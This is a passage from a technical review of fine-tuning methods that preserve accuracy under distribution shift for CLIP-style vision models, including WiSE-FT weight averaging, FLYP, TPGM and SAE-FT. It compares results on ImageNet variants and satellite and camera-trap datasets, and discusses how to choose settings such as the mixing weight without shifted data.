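The two models pretrained on web images have the highest zero-shot accuracy but the lowest accuracy after fine-tuning. They then average about 22%, while the model trained only on ImageNet-1K averages about 43%.

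An untrained final layer is unlikely to explain these losses. Hwang and colleagues' models had all trained on ImageNet-1K before the experiment, so they already had a suitable final layer. LP-FT made almost no difference to the web-trained models. Linear probing lowered their accuracy by only two points, so nearly all of the loss came from changing the features.

The main text gives a single learning rate for all the models, which may have been too high for the web-trained networks. A 38-point loss is far larger than the losses from fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, and Wortsman and colleagues had already shown how sensitive CLIP is to the learning rate. Tuning it separately for each model would show how much of the difference comes from the pretraining data. The amount of data is also not the only difference, since the web-trained models learned from images and captions while the ImageNet models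 learned from labels. However, Hwang and colleagues report that the collapse occurred after pretraining on 400 million LAION images but not on 100 million, which suggests that scale plays some part.

The results are still a useful warning because a developer with a few thousand labelled pictures may well use standard settings. But they do not show that a carefully fine-tuned web model would be less robust than an ImageNet model.

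Fine-tuning on one variant can also improve a model on the others. For the ImageNet-1K model, training on ImageNet-Sketch raised average accuracy on the other seven datasets by 4.4 points, and training on ImageNet-R raised it by 2.8. Some of this gain comes from shared images rather than generalisation, because ImageNet-R reuses drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Training on ImageNet-A lowered the average by 4.0 points, possibly because its photographs are an unusual selection.

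### When fine-tuning helps

Fine-tuning can do less harm to accuracy under shift when the pretrained model is poor at the task. Zero-shot CLIP does badly on FMoW-WILDS, probably because web captions rarely describe land use seen from above. Wortsman and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the earlier years from 28.0% to 73.3%, and its worst-region accuracy on the later years from 23.8% to 46.0%. The gap between these two measures grew from 4 points to 27, but even the fine-tuned model's worst-region accuracy was higher than zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy on the earlier years.

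This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' satellite result. They compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which also learns from labelled satellite images, and they tested on regions missing from the training data, whereas the test regions in FMoW-WILDS also appear in training. Fine-tuning can be much better than no training on the task but worse than linear probing in a new region.

Kumar and colleagues' theory also predicts that fine-tuning should outperform linear probing on OOD data when the pretrained features are weak. This happened in their experiments when they replaced the pretrained network with one trained using an older version of the same method.

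*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a broader exception. It compared seven ways of adapting a model, each trained on six domains in turn. Full fine-tuning had the highest average OOD robustness, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. The other methods were close to full fine-tuning. Models trained on ordinary photographs, the domain closest to the pretraining data, reached 64%, while those trained on infographics or quick drawings reached 72 to 73%.

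Weak features could explain part of this result. If the pretrained network represents quick drawings poorly, a new final layer cannot fix that, but fine-tuning can improve the features. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite when they trained on DomainNet's sketches, though fine-tuning also failed there on ID data. Whether fine-tuning beats linear probing under shift therefore seems to depend on how well the pretrained features suit the task, which researchers cannot reliably measure without OOD labels.

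The effect on unrelated tasks is also unclear. Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on eight other datasets, including cars, flowers and satellite images. Average accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.2% for ViT-B/32 but rose from 64.9% to 71.5% for ViT-B/16. Models this similar should respond in much the same way, so both results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

The accuracy that CLIP models lose under shift after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs remains a standard research problem. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that fine-tuning these models often causes a notable loss of out-of-distribution robustness. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that penalizing complexity during fine-tuning improves CLIP over ordinary fine-tuning, both on ImageNet and on all five shifted tests.

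## Fine-tuning methods that preserve accuracy under shift

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its ImageNet accuracy by 13 points but lowers its accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A by about as much. Since 2021, researchers have proposed many ways to keep the gain without the drop. Most hold the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one. Some average the weights or limit how far they move, while others keep the original training loss or limit how much the network's features change.

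### Averaging the weights: WiSE-FT

Wortsman and colleagues proposed WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), which is also the simplest of these methods. A developer fine-tunes the model as usual, then averages the original and fine-tuned versions weight by weight. If θ₀ stands for the zero-shot model's weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned model's, the new weights are

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

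where the mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, a weight that was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it becomes 0.4. This requires no further training, and the averaged model runs as fast as either original.

The table gives scores, in percent, for CLIP ViT-B/16 from the zero-shot model (α = 0) to the fully fine-tuned one (α = 1). The average also includes ObjectNet.

| α | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted tests |
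|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 69.9 | 53.1 | 80.1 | 54.6 | 63.0 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| 0.75 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 73.9 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 |

As α increases, every score rises to a peak above both endpoints and then falls. Scores peak at an α of 0.2 to 0.3 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and at 0.4 on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 they peak at about 0.7, because more of what the model learns during fine-tuning is useful there.

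At α = 0.5, the averaged model is 0.4 points more accurate than the fine-tuned one on ImageNet and 9.2 points more accurate on the shifted tests. Averaging also restores some of the robustness that fine-tuning removed. The line for ordinary models predicts that the averaged model will score 70.5% on ImageNet-V2 (1.11 × 81.7 − 20.2), so its effective robustness is 2.3 points, compared with 6.3 before fine-tuning and 0.9 after ordinary fine-tuning.

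A larger CLIP model gained 8.3 points on the shifted tests and 0.6 on ImageNet. A network that Google had pretrained on its collection of 300 million images gained less. Its best trade-off was at α = 0.8, where accuracy rose 2.2 points under shift and stayed within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's on ImageNet.

### Why an average can beat both models

When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, each class's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, so averaging the two models' weights gives the same result as averaging their scores.

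Suppose the zero-shot model scores a cartoon of a hound 8 for "hound" and 4 for "mop", while the fine-tuned model scores it 5 and 6. The averages are 6.5 and 5, so the combined answer is "hound". The zero-shot model then scores a photograph of a Norfolk terrier 5 for "Norfolk terrier" and 6 for "Norwich terrier", while the fine-tuned model scores it 9 and 5. The averages are 7 and 5.5, so the combined answer is "Norfolk terrier". Each model got one picture wrong, but the average is right on both because each model was more confident when it was right.

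Wortsman and colleagues found that the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and for the zero-shot model under shift. When the two models' predictions differed, the combined model's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often on the shifted tests, except on ImageNet-V2.

This explanation is only an analogy when the whole network is fine-tuned, because a network's output is not a linear function of all its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a network that does no better than chance. WiSE-FT works because the fine-tuned model started from the pretrained one and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. Researchers still don't know why that line also passes through models that do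 better under shift.

Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models restores more of the original features than averaging their outputs, and it needs only one network at test time instead of two. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, compared features using an index on which 1 means that two models represent images in essentially the same way. The fine-tuned model scored 0.40 against the zero-shot model. Averaging the two models' features raised this to 0.67, and averaging their weights raised it to 0.83.

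WiSE-FT's weight averaging can fail if fine-tuning moves the weights too far. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that its own training method may move them outside the region where averaging works, so it also tests training a network to imitate the WiSE-FT model's outputs.

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best version. *Model soups* (2022) instead averages the weights of several versions. The averaged model often does better than the best single version and needs no extra computation at test time.

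### Keeping CLIP's training loss: FLYP

CLIP is pretrained to match images with texts. Ordinary fine-tuning instead trains it to choose from a fixed list of classes, and usually changes only the image network. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces FLYP, a method that keeps the matching task. FLYP turns each label into a description such as "a photo of a goldfish" and continues training both the image and text networks on the resulting pairs.

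For a batch of B pairs, let fᵢ be the image network's output for image i and gᵢ the text network's output for its description, both scaled to length 1. The loss is

−Σᵢ log [exp(fᵢ·gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·gⱼ)] − Σᵢ log [exp(fᵢ·gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ·gᵢ)].

The first sum is small when each image is closer to its own description than to the others in the batch, and the second is small when each description is closer to its own image than to the other images.

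Goyal and colleagues found that removing an apparent flaw from this loss lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a tumour-detection task with only two classes. The apparent flaw is that the loss pushes each image away from the descriptions of all other images in the batch, including those of the same class. If a batch contains two goldfish, for example, training pushes each image away from the other's description, although both descriptions are correct. With 1,000 equally common classes and batches of 512, about 40% of images share a class with another image in the batch.

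"Finetune Like You Pretrain" also tested whether a single part of FLYP explains its results. Training both the image and text networks with the ordinary classification loss did worse than FLYP, and so did using FLYP's loss with the text network frozen. Using one description template instead of 80 made no difference. The paper concludes that fine-tuning should match pretraining as a whole, but does not explain why this helps.

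On ImageNet, FLYP scored 82.6%, compared with 81.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and it averaged 60.2% on the five shifted tests, compared with 54.8%. LP-FT, which trains the final layer before the rest of the network, did about as well as FLYP under shift, at 60.5%. FLYP scored higher than LP-FT under shift only when weight averaging was added to each method, with 63.2% for FLYP, 61.8% for LP-FT and 61.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the camera-trap dataset iWildCam-WILDS, a larger FLYP model with weight averaging also beat a model soup, which averages the weights of several models, in this case more than 70.

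### Limiting the distance from the pretrained weights

Another approach restricts how far the weights can move during training. The simplest version adds a penalty proportional to ‖θ − θ₀‖², the squared distance from the pretrained weights. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, a penalty of this kind raised average accuracy under shift from 54.8% to 57.9%, less than half the gain from WiSE-FT.

*Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) sets a limit instead of a penalty. Its method, TPGM, draws an imaginary sphere around the pretrained weights and moves the weights back to its surface whenever training takes them outside. If the radius is γ and the weights have moved a distance D greater than γ, the projected weights are

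θ₀ + (γ/D)(θ − θ₀).

If the weights have moved 10 units and the radius is 4, the model keeps 40% of the change. This is the same calculation as WiSE-FT with α = 0.4, but TPGM repeats it during training, so the network can adapt to the limit. TPGM also learns the radii. It updates the weights on the training images, then adjusts the radii to reduce the loss on separate validation images.

In Chopra and colleagues' experiments with CLIP ViT-B/32, TPGM moved the weights by 11% of their original size and WiSE-FT by 8%, compared with 38% for ordinary fine-tuning. A later method, SPD (selective projection decay), also belongs to this group. Staying close to the pretrained weights did not protect the WiSE-FT model against adversarial perturbations. It classified none of the perturbed images correctly, while Chopra and colleagues' own method, GRACE, which trains against such perturbations, classified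 22.4% correctly.

How a method limits the distance also seems to matter. Wortsman and colleagues tried smaller learning rates, shorter training and a distance penalty, and none matched the best trade-offs from weight averaging. The only alternative that matched them was a running average of the weights during training, which is itself a form of weight averaging.

### Restricting changes to the features: SAE-FT

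Two networks with similar weights can still represent an image differently, so some methods constrain the features directly. Morelli and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an image's features as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. For ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 2,048 patterns, and each image uses 16 of them. Many of the patterns correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint.

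If r is the list of features that CLIP produces for an image, the autoencoder computes

s = TopK(Wₑr),

where Wₑ is a matrix and TopK keeps the 16 largest values and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix, W_d, turns s back into an approximation of r. Morelli and colleagues train the autoencoder on the zero-shot model's features and then freeze it.

Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the ordinary classification loss. Let Δr be the change in an image's features since fine-tuning began and Δs the change in its pattern strengths. The first penalty is

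‖Δr − W_dΔs‖²,

which is large when the features change in a way that the dictionary cannot express. The second is proportional to the total strength of patterns that were inactive for that image in the zero-shot model. Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen or weaken the patterns already present but has to pay for adding new ones. In one example, the zero-shot model mistakes a fire truck for a pickup truck. SAE-FT corrects this by giving more weight to the ladder and less to the red paint.

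The average overlap between the dictionary patterns active before and after fine-tuning was 19% for ordinary fine-tuning, 43% for WiSE-FT and 78% for SAE-FT.

A much simpler penalty, λ‖Δr‖², keeps the features close to their original values without a dictionary and gives almost the same accuracy as SAE-FT. Morelli and colleagues call the difference marginal. The benefit to accuracy seems to come from limiting how much the features change, while the dictionary mainly makes the changes easier to interpret. The dictionary adds only about 5% to the training time, but it has to be set up carefully. With 32 active patterns per image instead of 16, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 78.5% to 72.0%, though the researchers did not retune the penalties for that test.

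### Comparison on CLIP ViT-B/16

The next table compares these methods on the same CLIP model. It includes CaRot and StarFT, two newer variants of FLYP. CaRot also trains the model to match the predictions of a running average of its own weights. StarFT uses descriptions written by a language model to discourage reliance on misleading cues. The simplicity penalty, from *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, discourages outputs that change in complicated ways as one image blends into another. All scores are percentages, and the average covers the four ImageNet variants shown.

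| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | Average of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 2021 study | 81.3 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 54.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, later study | 81.3 | 71.7 | 49.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 59.2 |
| Simplicity penalty | 82.2 | 72.0 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 39.8 | 56.4 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 72.9 | 49.1 | 60.5 |
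| FLYP | 82.6 | 72.7 | 49.8 | 71.4 | 48.5 | 60.6 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 74.3 | 51.9 | 76.2 | 51.3 | 63.4 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 73.8 | 52.5 | 77.7 | 53.7 | 64.4 |
| Squared penalty on feature changes | 82.8 | 73.9 | 53.1 | 78.6 | 52.4 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 53.4 | 78.5 | 52.6 | 64.6 |

The scores come from several studies with different training settings. The two ordinary fine-tuning rows have the same ImageNet accuracy, but their averages under shift differ by more than four points. A method's gain is therefore clearest when measured against the baseline from its own study. The first row is the baseline for WiSE-FT and the simplicity penalty, while Morelli and colleagues compare FLYP, CaRot, StarFT and SAE-FT with the second.

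Some differences between methods also come from randomness in training. When *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* repeated ordinary fine-tuning three times, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 points on most tests and 0.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. For SAE-FT, it was at most 0.1 on most tests but 0.4 on ImageNet-A. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so chance could explain a gap of up to roughly 0.3 points. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, chance could explain a gap of about one point.

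WiSE-FT's 9.5-point gain over its baseline is far larger than noise, and the simplicity penalty's 1.8-point gain is also larger than noise. FLYP clearly improves on its baseline on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, but its gains of 0.1 points on ImageNet-R and 0.7 on ImageNet-Sketch could be due to chance.

The last four methods in the table are nearly tied under shift, with averages between 64.4% and 64.6%. The three newer ones beat WiSE-FT by at least a point on ImageNet itself and by about a point on ImageNet-V2, which is roughly the gain expected from their higher ImageNet accuracy. Five years of work after WiSE-FT have improved ImageNet accuracy more than accuracy under shift, at least on this model.

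The order changes slightly on the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, where StarFT averages 76.2%, SAE-FT 76.0% and WiSE-FT 75.8%. Morelli and colleagues also tested a newer model, SigLIP2. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average on the four variants from 71.8% to 60.5%, so newer pretraining has not removed the problem. The average was 72.8% with WiSE-FT and 73.0% with SAE-FT.

### Results on satellite images

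Zero-shot CLIP is already good at classifying photographs of ordinary objects, so a fine-tuned model that stays close to it keeps much of that ability. But zero-shot CLIP is poor at classifying the satellite images in FMoW-WILDS. The table gives ViT-B/16 results from Morelli and colleagues, in percent.

| Method | Earlier years, average | Later years, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 20.4 | 18.7 |
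| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| FLYP | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| CaRot | 51.9 | 26.8 |
| StarFT | 68.4 | 41.0 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.9 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
| Squared penalty on feature changes | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 69.2 | 42.8 |

The gains on the ImageNet variants carry over only partly to satellite images. SAE-FT and the simple feature penalty are best on both, but they beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.6 points on satellite images, compared with more than five on the ImageNet variants. CaRot has the highest ImageNet accuracy but does far worse than ordinary fine-tuning on satellite images. Better settings might fix that, but its ImageNet scores would have misled a developer choosing a method for satellite images.

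FLYP's advantage is uncertain. Goyal and colleagues measured worst-region accuracy of 41.3% for FLYP and 39.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, with 95% margins of 0.8 and 0.7 points over five runs, but FLYP has no lead in the later comparison. LP-FT scored 40.4% in Goyal and colleagues' tests, with a margin of one point, so it is also hard to distinguish from the other methods.

For WiSE-FT, the best mixing weight on FMoW-WILDS is close to the fine-tuned end. Moving from α = 0.9 to 0.5 costs 7.7 points on the earlier years and 1.8 in the worst region of the later ones. On iWildCam-WILDS, where the zero-shot model is weaker still, moving from the best α of 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the score from 44.8 to 38.6 with familiar cameras and from 33.1 to 30.8 with new ones. (The score is macro F1, which gives each kind of animal equal weight.)

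However, Wortsman and colleagues had found that averaging with α = 0.5 worked well on both datasets with a larger CLIP model. Worst-region accuracy on FMoW-WILDS rose from 46.0% to 49.5%, while accuracy on the earlier years fell by only 0.3 points. The iWildCam-WILDS score on new cameras rose from 39.9 to 46.1. The larger model was also poor at the satellite task before fine-tuning, so low zero-shot accuracy does not always make averaging useless. Model size and fine-tuning settings may also matter, but the two studies differ in both, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

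### Choosing the settings without shifted data

Most of these methods have a setting that trades in-distribution accuracy against accuracy under shift, such as α in WiSE-FT or the strength of a penalty. If researchers choose this setting using ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A scores, the reported result is better than a developer could expect on an unmeasured shift. Readers can calculate the size of this difference for WiSE-FT because Wortsman and colleagues published the ViT-B/16 scores for 21 values of α.

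| Rule for choosing α | α | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 1 | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| Highest ImageNet accuracy | about 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| Highest average under shift | 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 |

Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy alone still gives a gain of 6.8 points, out of a possible 9.7. Goyal and colleagues chose all their settings, including α, on in-distribution validation images and found a similar gain of 6.5 points. So most of WiSE-FT's benefit on these tests can be had without using the shifted data.

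A fixed α of 0.5 does even better here, and Wortsman and colleagues recommend it when a developer knows nothing about the shift. Their main evidence comes from six further datasets, where it raised accuracy under shift by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered ID performance by at most 0.3 points. The largest gain was on the video test YTBB-Robust, where the averaged model scored 89.7%, still below the 95.8% that the zero-shot model scored without any fine-tuning.

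The later results for ViT-B/16 on satellite and camera-trap images show that α = 0.5 is not always safe. ID accuracy also fell sharply in both cases, so ID validation would have caught the failures. When Goyal and colleagues chose α this way on FMoW-WILDS, averaging gave the existing methods no gain. A sensible compromise would be to take the smallest α whose ID accuracy is within half a point of the best. In Wortsman and colleagues' ImageNet results, this rule picks α = 0.55, which gives an average accuracy of 62.6% under shift. On the satellite images, it would rule out 0.5. The rule comes from these same published results, so it needs testing on other datasets before anyone relies on it.

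*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) also uses in-distribution (ID) validation to choose α from 0, 0.5 and 1 for CLIP on the tumour-detection dataset Camelyon17. For pretrained models that cannot classify zero-shot, it replaces the zero-shot model in the average with a linear-probed one, so the method is not limited to CLIP and similar models.

Other settings, such as the learning rate, are harder to choose using in-distribution data. When Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate from a very small value to a moderate one, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 points but accuracy under shift fell by 8. Weight averaging removed this trade-off even at the higher learning rate, which makes the choice less of a problem.

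SAE-FT is also sensitive to its penalty strength, but less so. Morelli and colleagues report their main results at a strength of 70, with 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 64.6% on the four variants. A strength of 50 gives the highest ImageNet accuracy they found, 83.2%, but lowers the average on the variants to 64.3%. Choosing the strength by ImageNet accuracy would therefore have eliminated SAE-FT's small lead over WiSE-FT under shift.

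Researchers have also compared methods on the same few ImageNet variants for years, and a new method is easier to publish if it beats the previous best. If 20 equally good methods have average scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest score will typically be about 0.2 points above their true average. That is as large as the differences between the leading methods in 2026. Such selection cannot explain WiSE-FT's gain of more than nine points.

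Tests used less often for this purpose give some independent evidence. Morelli and colleagues took ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested them, without further training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other collections of everyday objects. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 86.7% to 83.1%. WiSE-FT kept it at 86.5%, while SAE-FT and the simple feature penalty both reached 87.8%. Constraining the features may therefore have an advantage over weight averaging that the ImageNet variants do not show. Testing on a new collection of renditions, gathered the same way as ImageNet-R, would show more directly whether years of reuse have inflated the scores.
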